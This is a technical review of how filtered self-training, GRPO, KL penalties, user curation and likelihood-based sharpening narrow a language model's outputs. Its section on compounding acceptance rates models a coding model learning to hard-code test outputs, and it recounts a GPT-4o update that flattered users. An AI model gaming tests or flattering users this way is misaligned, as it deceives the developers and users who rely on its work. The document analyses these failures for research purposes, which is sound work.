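*Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (Lochab, Li and Zhang, 2026) analyses how training with GRPO divides probability among correct responses. Its first theorem is that any model with all its probability on correct responses maximises the expected reward. A model that always gives A therefore gets the same expected reward as one that gives A, B and C a third of the time each. Filtered self-training also favours neither model, because an ideal round would leave both unchanged. It reaches p₁ only because it starts from the base model and preserves the odds between correct responses.

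Their next theorems concern the path that training takes. GRPO draws K samples for a prompt and gives every correct one the same positive weight, w. A correct response y appears K·p(y) times on average, so its expected contribution to the update is w·K·p(y)·∇ln p(y). Now take two correct responses, y₁ and y₂, of which y₁ is more likely. In one step, the expected change in ln(p(y₁)/p(y₂)) is

η·w·K·(p(y₁) − p(y₂))

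where η is the learning rate. This is always positive, so the more likely response pulls ahead on average, and it does so faster as the gap widens. Once p(y) is far below 1/K, the chance that y appears in a batch at all is only about K·p(y). Lochab and colleagues call the loss irreversible at that point, since a response that never appears gets no reinforcement.

The proofs assume a finite list of responses, each with its own score in a softmax, and no penalty for moving away from the base model. The researchers interpret each item as a group of solutions that use the same strategy. The formula treats w as a constant, but in GRPO it depends on how many samples in the batch are correct. At a pass rate of Z, w is about √((1 − Z)/Z), which is 0.73 when Z is 65% and 0.10 when Z is 99%, and it is zero when the whole batch is correct. The gap between y₁ and y₂ therefore widens more slowly as the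 pass rate on a prompt rises. "Irreversible" is too strong for a real language model, because all its responses depend on the same parameters, and training on one response can make another more likely if they have steps in common.

Lochab and colleagues also ran an experiment that closely fits their assumptions. They used GRPO to train a model that chose among 20 tokens, three of which were correct, with five runs of 300 steps from each of three starting points. When the correct tokens' initial probabilities were in the ratio 4:2:1, the most likely one came to dominate in all five runs, and the entropy among the correct tokens fell to 16% of its maximum. Ideal filtering would have left it at 87%. From a more even ratio of 1.5:1.2:1, the same token still dominated in all five runs, and entropy fell to 32%, compared with 99% under ideal filtering.

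One token also came to dominate in every run that started from equal probabilities. It was the first token in three runs and each of the other two in one run. Chance created the initial imbalance in these runs, and the updates amplified it. To counter this, the researchers propose a penalty that pushes correct responses toward equal probability.

### Penalties for leaving the base model

Many reinforcement learning systems subtract a penalty of β times the KL divergence from the base model, so distributions that produce only correct responses no longer all score the same. The best distribution is then the base distribution with the probability of every correct response multiplied by e^(1/β) and the result rescaled. As Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026) note in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*, this preserves the base model's odds between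 equally correct responses. With β at 0.5, the right answer in the five-response example would have a probability of 0.93, and A would still be twice as likely as B. As β approaches zero, the best distribution approaches p₁, but at exactly zero all distributions that produce only correct responses score the same again.

However, training may not reach the best distribution. Kruszewski and colleagues attribute the loss of variety to the direction of the KL divergence. Reinforcement learning in effect minimises KL(model ‖ target), while log-loss training on filtered samples minimises KL(target ‖ model). If the target is p₁ and the model always gives A, KL(model ‖ target) is only 0.49 nats, but KL(target ‖ model) is infinite because the model never gives B or C. If the model instead keeps the right odds among A, B and C but gives wrong answers 10% of the time, KL(model ‖ target) is infinite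 and KL(target ‖ model) is 0.11 nats. Reinforcement learning therefore penalises missing solutions less than filtered training does, but penalises occasional errors more. Both divergences are zero at p₁, so the direction matters only when the model cannot match the target or training ends too early.

They tested this on theorem proving in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every proof. They trained a prover with 7 billion parameters on about 10,000 problems and kept 200 for testing. The model trained using GRPO without a penalty did much better than the starting model on a single attempt, but the starting model did better when both had 16 attempts. Many problems of medium difficulty became easy after training, but the trained model failed in all 256 attempts at others that the starting model had sometimes solved. On one problem they examined closely, the GRPO model wrote the same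 proof all 16 times.

A compromise between the two divergences, weighted toward the one that filtered training uses, gave the best pass@256 and made only three problems unsolvable. GRPO with a strong penalty made similarly few unsolvable, but both methods also made fewer problems easy. The results support the theory, but they come from one model and one kind of task, and the researchers could not tell whether the narrowing came from the training path or from the limits of what the model could represent.

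### Departures from the ideal

Conditioning can only rescale probabilities that the base model already has. If p₀(y) is zero, so is p₁(y), and if Z is zero, there is nothing to train on. Davis and Recht stress that no refinement of the policy gradient avoids this problem. A low pass rate often has the same effect as a pass rate of zero, since a model that passes 0.1% of the time has an 88% chance of producing no correct answer in 128 samples.

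*Beyond Repeated Sampling* (2026) identifies 1,382 competition mathematics problems that Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct failed to solve in 128 attempts, with the same model judging the answers. When Singh and colleagues compared human and model solutions, their model had produced a correct solution for only about 5,000 of the 7,500 MATH training questions.

An answer check, as in STaR, also passes flawed reasoning that happens to reach the right answer. If response C reached it through two errors that cancelled out, an ideal round would still raise its probability from 0.05 to 0.077, and later rounds would keep it there. *ReGenesis* (2024), in which a model writes its own reasoning for training, also filters by answers. Like STaR, it uses the right answer as a hint on questions the model fails, but only while the model drafts guidance and an outline. The model then writes the final reasoning without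 the hint, which makes it harder to work backwards from the answer.

Later rounds may remove some bad reasoning if it is a general habit and the model gets new questions each round. If each question has five options, sound reasoning always passes, and bad reasoning passes only by chance, one time in five, then each round multiplies the odds of sound reasoning by five. Repeating the same questions helps less, because a model that has memorised its lucky answers will pass every time.

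Easy questions also dominate the training data, because the number of accepted samples is proportional to the pass rate. With 32 samples each, a question with a 90% pass rate supplies about 29 accepted responses and one with a 5% pass rate supplies 1.6, so the easy question makes up 95% of the pair's data. Pooling the samples this way cancels the extra weight that the logarithm gives to hard questions, and the first training step becomes the same as REINFORCE's. The cap of ten solutions per question in ReST-EM reduces the easy question's share to 86%, and a cap that keeps solutions at random preserves the expected odds between A, B and C. Using an equal number of accepted samples per question would restore the logarithm's weighting. A model that fit the data perfectly would reach p₁ on every prompt regardless of these proportions, but a real model can't, so prompts with more data have more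 influence on it.

The derivation treats each prompt separately, but training on one prompt changes the model's responses to others, sometimes for the better. Singh and colleagues found that a PaLM 2 model trained on its own MATH solutions also improved on Big-Bench Hard, a set of 23 difficult tasks, when it reasoned step by step. But further rounds of training on programming problems lowered scores on HumanEval, a separate test.

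Shared parameters can also change the odds that an ideal round would preserve. If most accepted solutions to easy prompts use A's method, training may make that method more likely on all prompts, including those where only B's method works. The next round would then accept fewer samples from those prompts, and A's method would make up a larger share of the training data.

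## Filtering with ratings or unreliable checks

There is no exact check for most of what people ask of a language model, so developers rely on human ratings, reward models or incomplete tests, which accept some responses more often than others. A second round of training with such a filter shifts the model's distribution again, and over repeated rounds small differences in acceptance rates can grow into large differences in probability.

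### How acceptance rates compound

Let a(y) be the probability that the filter accepts response y. In an ideal round, the new probability of y is proportional to its old probability times a(y). The next round multiplies by a(y) again, so after t rounds

p_t(y) ∝ p₀(y) · a(y)^t

With an exact check, the acceptance rate a(y) is always 0 or 1. Raising it to a power doesn't change it, so the distribution stops changing after one round. With acceptance rates between 0 and 1, each round multiplies the odds of one response over another by the ratio of their acceptance rates.

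Suppose one in 1,000 of a coding model's responses uses an exploit, a way to pass the tests without solving the problem, such as hard-coding the expected outputs. Responses that use the exploit always pass and all others pass half the time, so the odds of the exploit start at 1 to 999 and double every round. It appears in 3% of responses after five rounds, 51% after ten and 89% after thirteen. The share of responses that pass the tests rises from 50% to 75% in ten rounds, so a developer who watches only the pass rate will think the model is getting better at programming.

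The number of rounds until the odds are even is ln 999 divided by the logarithm of the ratio of acceptance rates. If the tests accept other responses 90% of the time, that is about 66 rounds. The number of rounds therefore depends heavily on the gap in acceptance rates and less on the exploit's initial rarity. With the original 50% acceptance rate, an exploit ten times rarer would need only three or four more rounds.

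This happens only if the gap persists. If the tests always give the same program the same result and the model sees the same problems every round, an ideal first round removes every failing program. The remaining honest programs then pass as reliably as the exploit, and its share stops growing. But on hard problems, that one round can increase the exploit's share a lot. Where the model finds an honest solution only once in 1,000 attempts, the exploit makes up half of the accepted programs after the first round. The gap persists when raters are inconsistent, or when each round includes new problems on which honest attempts still often fail.

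A fixed threshold on a fixed score accepts or rejects a given response the same way in every round, so only the first round of filtering changes the distribution. A rule that keeps the best tenth of each batch changes it every round, because the cutoff rises as the model improves. After three ideal rounds of that rule, only the top-scoring thousandth of the base model's distribution remains. The rising thresholds in ReST also keep changing the distribution.

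A graded filter can first improve a model and then make it worse. In the five-response example, suppose a rater accepts each of the correct responses A, B and C 80% of the time. The rater accepts D, a wrong answer with a persuasive explanation, 90% of the time, and E, an obviously wrong answer, 30% of the time.

| | Base model | After 1 round | After 5 rounds | After 10 rounds | After 20 rounds |
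|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer (A, B and C) | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.44 | 0.20 |
| D, wrong but persuasive | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.80 |
| E, obviously wrong | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.001 | near 0 | near 0 |
| Share the rater accepts | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

Accuracy rises in the first round because the rater rejects most copies of E. After that, little of E is left to remove, and D's small advantage determines the outcome. The share of outputs the rater accepts rises throughout. Gulcehre and colleagues found a similar pattern in translation, where the reward kept rising after human raters had stopped seeing an improvement.

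Compounding can also help, even with a weak rater. If a rater accepts right answers 60% of the time and wrong ones 40% of the time, ten ideal rounds would raise accuracy in the example from 65% to 99%. The result depends on whether the rater's errors favour particular wrong answers.

### When users pick one of several outputs

The image generator Midjourney shows users four images for each prompt and lets them enlarge the one they like. The dataset JourneyDB contains the enlarged images, so a model trained on it learns from the users' choices. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) analyses what happens when a model generates K outputs at a time, users pick one from each set, and the next model trains on the picks.

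They assign every output x a reward r(x), which represents how much users like it. A user who sees x₁ to x_K picks x_k with probability

e^r(x_k) / (e^r(x₁) + … + e^r(x_K))

This is the Bradley–Terry model of choice, a standard model of comparisons between two options, extended to K of them. If retraining fits the picks perfectly, the new distribution is

p_{t+1}(x) = p_t(x) · E[K·e^r(x) / (e^r(x) + e^r(x₁) + … + e^r(x_{K−1}))]

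where the average runs over K − 1 competing outputs from the current model. The factor that multiplies p_t(x) is always less than K, so smaller sets slow the process down. Take an exploit with a base probability of 0.001 that users pick whenever it appears. With four options, its probability reaches 64% after five rounds. With two options, this takes ten rounds.

Ferbach and colleagues prove that the average of e^r grows in every round by at least

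((K − 1)/K) · Var[e^r] / e^r*

where r* is the highest reward within the base model's reach. The more the outputs differ in reward, the faster the average rises, and as the variation runs out, progress slows. When K is very large, the gain is exactly the variance of e^r divided by its average. Biologists know the same relation as Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection, with fitness in place of e^r. The average eventually approaches e^r*, and the variance approaches zero. The proof assumes that rewards have an upper limit and that the base model gives some probability to outputs near it.

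If the base model also gives some probability to outputs whose reward is exactly r*, the loop converges to the base model restricted to those outputs. Their relative odds stay the same because each round multiplies an output's probability by a factor that depends only on its reward. A single ideal round with an exact check for the highest reward would produce the same distribution.

However, exact ties in reward are probably rare among real outputs. When K is large, each round multiplies the odds of x over y by e^(r(x) − r(y)). A reward difference of 0.1 doubles the odds about every seven rounds, so even when users like two responses almost equally, the model will increasingly favor the one with the higher reward. The theorem also assumes that users' tastes never change, samples are unlimited, the model can represent any distribution, and the training set contains only picked outputs. Mixing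 in real data at every round prevents the full collapse.

### Each round weakens an implicit penalty

Ferbach and colleagues also connect this loop to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers fit a reward model to people's comparisons and then train a language model to score well on it. With the usual KL penalty of weight β, the best distribution is proportional to p₀(x)·e^(r(x)/β).

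When K is large, t rounds of picking and retraining give a distribution proportional to p₀(x)·e^(t·r(x)). Maximizing the reward r with a KL penalty of weight β gives the same distribution when β = 1/t. One round corresponds to a penalty weight of 1, ten rounds to 0.1 and a hundred rounds to 0.01. Each additional round therefore has the same effect as weakening the penalty, even if nobody chose to weaken it.

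Filtering with acceptance rate a(y) is equivalent to giving y a reward of ln a(y), so in the coding example the exploit's reward is higher than that of other responses by ln 2, or about 0.69. The equivalence holds only between ideal distributions. When each choice is among only a few options, the loop shifts the distribution more slowly.

### Bias in the CIFAR-10 experiments

To test the theory, Ferbach and colleagues used an image generator trained on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training pictures in ten classes, such as planes and cats. In each round, the generator produced 50,000 images, simulated users selected 2,500 by comparing them, and the generator trained on those. A separate image classifier, which was right on 92% of test pictures, supplied the rewards.

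In one experiment, the reward was proportional to the classifier's probability that an image showed a plane. Over ten rounds, the generator's output collapsed to planes, as the theory predicts. Another experiment rewarded images that the classifier labeled confidently, whatever the class. The classifier was more confident about some classes than others, so this reward favored those classes, even though it looks like a neutral measure of quality. As the average reward rose, the classes' shares of the output became steadily more unequal. Three separate runs gave similar results.

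Precision, which measures how many generated images resemble real ones, went up. But a standard measure of distance from the real images got much worse, which Ferbach and colleagues attribute mainly to the unequal classes. Someone who looked at the images one at a time could have missed this imbalance. When real images made up two thirds of the training data, the classes stayed roughly balanced and the reward still rose before levelling off.

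These experiments show how a filter can unintentionally remove variety if its scores happen to correlate with something else. They used an image generator and simulated users, so they don't measure how fast the process would run in a language model with real users.

### Random errors and shared biases

Real raters make mistakes, and some may mislead on purpose. Wei and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, extend the analysis to a mixed population. A fraction φ of the users pick according to a different reward s, perhaps because a competing company pays them to spoil the data. When K is large, their update rule implies that the average of e^r changes in one round by

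(1 − φ)·Var[e^r]/E[e^r] + φ·Cov[e^r, e^s]/E[e^s]

Users who pick at random have a constant s, so the covariance is zero and they only slow the growth. If 30% of users pick at random, the gain in each round is 30% smaller, but the loop still moves toward what the others like. When the covariance is positive, the misleading users help. When it is negative, the average can fall or oscillate. Wei and Zhang show that adding real data is not always enough to protect the model in that case.

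Their concern is sabotage, but ordinary raters can also share a preference that the developers do not want. OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback* describes an early example from reinforcement learning. Labelers tended to prefer longer summaries, and the models converged to the longest length allowed, even though most of their improvement came from something other than length. Correcting for length reduced one model's win rate from 70% to 65%.

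*Aligning Large Language Models with Implicit Preferences from User-Generated Content* (2025) derived rewards from text that users had written and trained a model for three rounds, with new prompts each time. The model's length-corrected win rate rose by 13.7, 3.2 and 3.4 percentage points in successive rounds, to 37.5%. A single round with all the prompts reached 35.9%. The responses also became significantly longer, and the paper concluded that the method needed better length control.

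Users' ratings can reward flattery too. Lambert recounts in lecture slides on RLHF that OpenAI tuned an April 2025 update to GPT-4o on users' thumbs-up ratings. The updated model praised bad ideas and endorsed users' doubts. OpenAI's offline evaluations and tests with users had missed the problem, and the company withdrew the update within days. Three rounds, or one update, are too few to establish the exponential growth in the formula, but all three cases meet its main condition, which is that raters slightly and consistently favour a trait.

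### Does imitating good samples avoid the extremes?

If ratings reward the wrong things, it might be safer to imitate highly rated text than to maximise the rating. *Take 13: RLHF bad, conditioning good*, an Alignment Forum post by Charlie Steiner, argues for a version of this. People rate a collection of texts, and developers put each text's rating in front of it. A model trained to predict these rated texts learns what text with each rating looks like. To get a good answer, a user puts a high rating in the prompt.

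Steiner calls this conditioning and sees two advantages over RLHF. The model should keep more variety, because it tries to reproduce the range of texts that received the rating, whereas RLHF removes any variation that lowers the score. The model should also exploit raters' biases less. If the requested rating is high but people regularly achieve it, most texts with that rating will have received it for ordinary reasons. Steiner compares this to quantilization, choosing at random from the best few percent of options instead of taking the single best. If a quantilizer draws from the top tenth, no option becomes more than ten times as likely as before, so the probability of an exploit can rise from 0.001 to at most 0.01.

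According to the post, conditioning also has drawbacks. Predicting texts at every rating is harder than producing good ones, and performance tends to be worse. Conditioning still exploits raters to some extent, and more so as the requested score becomes more extreme. Steiner attributes the remaining danger to the responses that get the highest scores, whichever method finds them.

The acceptance formula supports the argument for a single round. Conditioning the base model on acceptance multiplies each response's probability by a(y) and renormalizes, as RLHF ideally would with a reward of ln a(y) and a penalty weight of 1. In the coding example, this raises the exploit's probability only from 0.001 to 0.002. But if each round samples from the previous round's conditioned model, the protection against the exploit weakens every time, and after ten rounds more than half the samples are exploits.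 A quantilizer that draws from the top tenth loses its protection in three rounds.

Steiner mentions Sam Marks's proposal to train such a model on its own new samples, so that developers never need to request a score far above those already seen. Each step would be moderate, but the steps could still add up to an extreme. The important difference is therefore between conditioning once on a fixed collection of texts and conditioning repeatedly on the model's own output.

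### What text-davinci-002 can show

OpenAI's text-davinci-002 seemed to be a counterexample to the hope that imitation preserves variety. *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), a post from the AI safety company Conjecture, documented that the model had undergone mode collapse, becoming far more confident and less varied than its base model. For example, when asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, it concentrated on 97. The post originally attributed the collapse to RLHF, with "due to RLHF" in its title.

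This turned out to be wrong. *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse* reported that OpenAI had not trained text-davinci-001 or text-davinci-002 with RLHF as described in its research paper. The evidence had been public since January 2022, in a footnote to OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022). According to the footnote, the models available to customers were trained on the same human feedback data as those in the paper, but with "a similar but slightly different training method".

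OpenAI later described the method in an index of its models for researchers. It had fine-tuned text-davinci-002 on human-written demonstrations and on model outputs that labelers gave the top quality score, 7 out of 7. OpenAI calls this method FeedME and lists the next model, text-davinci-003, as trained with PPO against a reward model, which is RLHF in the usual sense. So text-davinci-002 was trained to imitate highly rated samples, and its outputs still collapsed on some prompts.

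The case shows that imitating good samples does not guarantee variety. It is weaker evidence against Steiner's proposal, because OpenAI kept only samples with the highest possible rating, whereas Steiner would train on texts with every rating and then ask the model for a rating that people often reach. It is unclear when the narrowing happened. Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, said that the rated samples came from a mix of previously trained models, probably with very few from base models. Those models may already have been narrow, perhaps because of earlier rounds of feedback. OpenAI did not publish enough detail to separate the effects of the ratings, the earlier models and the fine-tuning itself.

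Another post from Conjecture, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, compared the base model with both of its successors. The collapse to 97 did not appear in text-davinci-003, the successor trained with RLHF. This may be because RLHF usually includes a KL penalty, which ordinary fine-tuning lacks. On some other prompts, though, the base model's answers were no more varied than those of the trained models.

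A commenter with long experience of the models' poetry disagreed, arguing that text-davinci-003 was much narrower because it wrote sentimental verse whatever the request, while text-davinci-002 changed style easily. The comparison had measured entropy over the next token, which can stay high even if every poem sounds alike. The post also cites OpenAI's finding that RLHF made GPT-4 less well calibrated. We can't rank the two methods from a handful of prompts and three models whose training differed in several ways. Both can narrow a model, and the choice between them probably matters less than how extreme the filter is and how many times its effects accumulate.

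### User curation between releases

User feedback can also reach a model without a planned training loop. People post the model outputs they find useful or entertaining and discard the rest, and developers then train the next model on text collected from the web. Corrêa, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) argue in *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* that this has already happened, since the web data for GPT-3.5 included text that people had generated with GPT-3 and chosen to share.

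They simulated the process with Qwen3 4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, and three kinds of planning puzzle: stacking blocks, directing Mars rovers and pushing boxes in the game Sokoban. In each generation, the model attempted 1,000 puzzles of one kind, and a program discarded the invalid plans. If a puzzle had several valid plans, they kept the shortest, assuming that users are more likely to share elegant solutions. They then fine-tuned the model on the best plans from all generations so far.

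After five generations, the number of solved puzzles had roughly tripled for blocks and Sokoban and increased fivefold for the rovers. The model also found longer plans. On the block puzzles, the base model's plans mostly had up to 20 steps, while many of the fifth generation's had up to 35. Curation accounted for most of the gain. The number of block puzzles solved rose from 52 to 154 with curation and from 52 to 79 without it, even though the last round of training used only 356 attempts with curation and 4,017 without. The experimenters tested the model on the same puzzles it had trained on, so some of the improvement may not carry over to new ones.

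Corrêa and colleagues prove that the link between filtered training and REINFORCE holds here too. Users' sharing habits determine the reward, and nobody writes it down, so developers may not know what they are training for. This reward could conflict with safety training, and a bias in what people share could build up over several releases.

The experiment did not test this concern, because its main filter was a program that checks plans perfectly. Real users judge by appearance, share what is funny or agreeable, and often don't check whether an answer is right. They are also unrepresentative. Ferbach and colleagues note that most of the people who rated images for one widely used dataset came from rich Western countries.

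The effect may be slow. If people share flattering answers 10% more often than plain ones, and each new model trains only on what they share, the odds of a flattering answer would double in about seven releases. Text written by people dilutes the effect, and developers' later training can reverse it. Groups of users with different tastes may keep several kinds of answer in circulation. Corrêa and colleagues ran their loop for up to ten generations and saw no clear signs of model collapse, but they do not know whether curation prevents or only delays it.

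Developers could also repeat curation deliberately. *If It's Nice, Do It Twice* (2025) proposes filtering a model's pretraining text according to a written constitution, training a new model on the result, and repeating the process for five to ten generations. People could inspect the documents each generation kept, which is easier than examining the inside of a model. A preliminary analysis in the paper suggests that the process would converge, but the paper does not test it. A biased filter can also converge, so people would still have to judge whether the final text is what they wanted.

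## Filtering by the model's own likelihood

Tests, raters and users all add information from outside the model. A loop can instead keep the responses to which the model assigns the highest probability. It is not obvious that this could help, because the model already had those probabilities before training.

Suppose a calibrated model assigns probabilities of 0.65, 0.25 and 0.10 to three possible answers on each of many questions. Those answers are then right on 65%, 25% and 10% of the questions. Sampling from these probabilities gives the right answer 0.65² + 0.25² + 0.10² = 49.5% of the time, while always choosing the most likely answer gives it 65% of the time. Accuracy rises by 15.5 points without any new information, but the model is no longer calibrated, because it now gives every answer with probability 1 and is wrong on 35% of the questions.

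The data-processing inequality limits such gains, because it implies that processing data cannot increase the information they carry about something else. If a base model never learned where a minor poet was born, a filter based on its own probabilities cannot reveal the place. But the theorem limits information, not accuracy, as the calculation above shows, and it does not limit what a model can work out from the information it has. For example, a Sudoku puzzle already determines its solution, so a model that fails to solve one needs more computation rather than more information.

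### What counts as a sharpened model

Huang and colleagues call any score that comes from the base model alone a self-reward. It could be the probability of a response, that probability adjusted for length, or a grade that the model writes when asked. Their theory uses the simplest choice, the log-likelihood:

r(y | x) = ln p₀(y | x)

Here x is a prompt, y is a complete response and p₀ is the base model. Let y*(x) be the likeliest response to x. A model p is (ε, δ)-sharpened if

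Pr over prompts [p(y*(x) | x) ≥ 1 − δ] ≥ 1 − ε

With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, the model must give the base model's most likely response a probability of at least 0.9 on at least 95% of prompts. In the five-response example, that leaves a total of at most 0.1 for all other responses, including B and C, which are correct. The definition does not require the most likely response to be correct, so whether sharpening improves the model depends on whether more likely responses tend to be correct.

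### Why the likeliest response is hard to find

Scoring a response takes a single pass through the model. Finding the most likely response means searching all possible responses, and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^470 responses of 100 tokens.

Greedy decoding can miss the most likely response. Suppose the first token is "X" with probability 0.6 or "Y" with probability 0.4. Three equally likely endings can follow X, but only one can follow Y. Greedy decoding starts with X and produces a response of probability 0.2, even though the response that starts with Y has probability 0.4.

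Huang and colleagues prove that finding a model's likeliest response is NP-hard in general, so no efficient method can do it in every case unless P equals NP. They construct a model whose likeliest response encodes how to divide the points of a network into two groups with as many links as possible between them. Finding that division is a well-known hard problem, even though sampling from the model and scoring its responses are both easy.

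However, if a single response has more than half of the total probability, greedy decoding always finds it, because each token in that response must also have more than half of the probability at its step. Training therefore only needs to raise the most likely response's probability above one half for greedy decoding to find it.

The hardness result also concerns the worst case. If the most likely response, y*, is reasonably probable, random sampling finds it quickly. Drawing ln(1/ρ)/p₀(y*) samples is enough to include it with probability at least 1 − ρ. Response A has a probability of 0.40, so eight samples have at least a 95% chance of including it.

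### Two ways to sharpen

Huang and colleagues' first method draws N responses to each prompt, keeps the one with the highest likelihood under the model, and fine-tunes the model on it with log-loss. If the most likely response, A, has probability 0.4 and N = 4, the method keeps A whenever it appears among the four samples, which happens with probability 1 − 0.6⁴ = 0.87.

The second method uses reinforcement learning. It maximises the average log-likelihood under the base model, minus β times the KL divergence from the base model. The best distribution is then

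p(y | x) ∝ p₀(y | x)^(1 + 1/β)

With β = 1, this squares every probability and rescales, as in the sharpening example at the start. With β = 0.5, it cubes them.

| Response | Final answer | Base model | Likeliest of 4 samples | KL penalty with β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | right | 0.40 | 0.870 | 0.721 |
| B | right | 0.20 | 0.015 | 0.090 |
| C | right | 0.05 | 0.00001 | 0.001 |
| D | wrong | 0.25 | 0.115 | 0.176 |
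| E | wrong | 0.10 | 0.0005 | 0.011 |
| Total for the right answer | | 0.65 | 0.885 | 0.813 |
| Entropy (nats) | | 1.42 | 0.43 | 0.82 |

Both methods raise accuracy here, and both favour the wrong response D over the correct response B.

The first method's effect compounds quickly over repeated rounds. Keeping the likeliest of N samples never changes how the responses rank by probability, so t ideal rounds have the same effect as one round with N^t samples. Two rounds with N = 4 are therefore equivalent to one round with 16 samples, and they raise A's probability to 0.9997.

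Whether the second method compounds over rounds depends on which model is used for the likelihoods and which for the penalty. If the base model is always used for both, the best distribution stays the same and later rounds change nothing. With β = 0.5, the exponent rises by 2 each round (3, 5, 7) if the latest model replaces the base model only in the penalty, and triples each round (3, 9, 27) if the latest model is used for both.

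The second method needs a very large exponent when the two likeliest responses are nearly tied. If their probabilities are 0.40 and 0.39, the exponent must reach about 87 before the first is nine times as likely as the second. The guarantees for reinforcement learning therefore assume a minimum margin between the likeliest response and the next. In this example, taking the likeliest of five samples returns the first response 92% of the time.

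### How many samples sharpening needs

The cost of sharpening depends on how easily the base model produces its own likeliest response. Huang and colleagues measure this with a coverage coefficient, the average over prompts of one divided by that response's probability:

C = E[1/p₀(y*(x) | x)]

For the five-response example, this is 1/0.40 = 2.5. A few difficult prompts can dominate the average. If 99 prompts each contribute 2 and the likeliest response to the hundredth has a probability of one in a million, C is about 10,000.

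Suppose a method can only draw responses from the base model and read their likelihoods. Let |Π| be the number of different models that training could produce. To push the likeliest response past one half on all but a fraction ε of prompts, any such method needs, in the worst case and up to a constant factor, at least

C · ln|Π| / (ε² · (1 + ln(C/ε)))

samples in total. Fine-tuning on the likeliest of N samples succeeds, except with probability ρ, using about

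C · ln(|Π|/ρ) · ln(1/δ) / (δ · ε²)

The two expressions match apart from logarithms and their dependence on δ. Both grow in proportion to C, and halving the share of failed prompts takes about four times as many samples.

Choosing the number of samples separately for each prompt can do better. In the version Huang and colleagues analyse, sampling stops once the number of samples times the highest likelihood found so far reaches ln(2/δ). With δ = 0.1, it would stop after eight samples on the example prompt if A had appeared by then. This stopping rule replaces the 1/ε² in the bound with 1/ε.

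These guarantees hold only if the model can represent the sharpened distribution, which is not always possible. Huang and colleagues construct a simple family of two-token models in which the base model has a single most likely response, but no model in the family gives that response more than half the probability.

Coverage is also hard to satisfy for long responses. If the most likely response has 200 tokens, each with a typical probability of 0.9, its total probability is less than one in a billion. Huang and colleagues point to evidence that models usually reach a right answer within a modest number of samples, but many different responses can contain that answer, and the coefficient concerns only one exact sequence of tokens. They also prove versions of their results that need much weaker coverage because they accept responses close to the most likely one.

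Exploration is another way around the problem. A reinforcement learning method can sample from the model it is training and add a bonus for trying unfamiliar responses, instead of waiting for the base model to produce its most likely response. What the method learns about some responses helps it predict the likelihood of others. In the theory, a measure of how well this knowledge carries over replaces C. For models that score each response by a weighted sum of d known features, C can grow exponentially with d, while the number of samples needed with exploration grows only polynomially. Huang and colleagues call this example stylised, because anyone who knew such a model's weights could sharpen it directly by multiplying them by a constant.

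### Tests on real models

Huang and colleagues tried likelihood filtering on seven models and six sets of questions: competition mathematics (MATH), school mathematics (GSM8K), true-or-false logic questions (ProntoQA), and college biology, physics and chemistry. For each question, they drew 50 responses at a temperature of 1 and kept the most likely one, without any training. The table gives the percentage change in accuracy relative to greedy decoding, so a rise from 20% to 22% would appear as 10.

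| Model | MATH | GSM8K | ProntoQA | Biology | Physics | Chemistry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 Mini | 0.7 | −2.8 | 17.0 | −4.2 | 4.5 | 3.8 |
| Phi-3.5 Mini | 9.9 | 4.1 | 3.2 | 5.9 | 6.0 | −0.9 |
| Phi-3 Small | −0.2 | 4.0 | −6.8 | 1.4 | 0.5 | −9.2 |
| Phi-3 Medium | −2.1 | −4.4 | 1.8 | −1.5 | 3.3 | −0.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 26.1 | 10.5 | −1.1 | 11.8 | 28.6 | 10.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −7.1 | −2.6 | 3.0 | −14.9 | 126.7 | 6.7 |
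| GPT-3.5 | 3.4 | −11.8 | −10.4 | −0.6 | 6.7 | −7.0 |

Accuracy rose in 24 of the 42 cases, and the median change was about +1.6%. The largest gain took Llama's accuracy in physics from 14.7% to about 33%, which is less impressive given that random guessing among the four options would score 25%. Likelihood filtering beat a single random sample in every case, but greedy decoding is a harder baseline because it already favours likely tokens.

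Huang and colleagues found two reasons for the losses. Some models were so weak on a task that their likelihoods were a poor guide. In other cases, such as GPT-3.5 on school mathematics, the filter chose short responses that skipped the reasoning. Each extra token multiplies a response's probability by a number no greater than one, so filtering by likelihood favours short responses. Dividing the log-likelihood by the number of tokens removes most of this bias. With that change, accuracy rose in 32 of the 42 cases, though majority voting did better still.

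Selecting by likelihood also missed many of the correct answers the models generated. Mistral generated at least one correct answer in 50 attempts on 81.9% of the MATH questions. It scored 23.0% with greedy decoding, and choosing the likeliest of the 50 answers raised this only to about 29%.

Huang and colleagues chose four combinations of model and task for their training experiments, all ones where filtering had looked promising. They ran one round, fine-tuning on the most likely of 50 responses to each prompt, and compared random samples from the new model with greedy responses from the old one. Phi-3.5 Mini's accuracy rose by 19.2% on MATH, 12.5% on ProntoQA and 1.8% on GSM8K, again in relative terms. Mistral's rose by 8.9% on MATH, with an uncertainty of 5.6, but it first fell steeply and took about 90% of the training steps to recover. These figures are somewhat inflated because they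 come from the best checkpoint of each run. They still show that a model can learn to produce directly what would otherwise take many samples to find.

### When likelier responses are better

Correct responses were clearly more likely under the model than incorrect ones in most of the comparisons that Huang and colleagues plotted. But those plots pool many questions, and the gap may arise because easy questions have shorter responses that are more often right. The filter chooses among responses to the same question, so correct responses need to be more likely than incorrect ones within each question.

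Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Power Sampling for LLM Reasoning*, give an exact test. They raise a model's response probabilities to a power α and rescale, which produces the same distribution as the KL-penalty method with α = 1 + 1/β. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) also studies this connection. If P is the chance of a correct response, then

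dP/dα = P · (1 − P) · (L_correct − L_incorrect)

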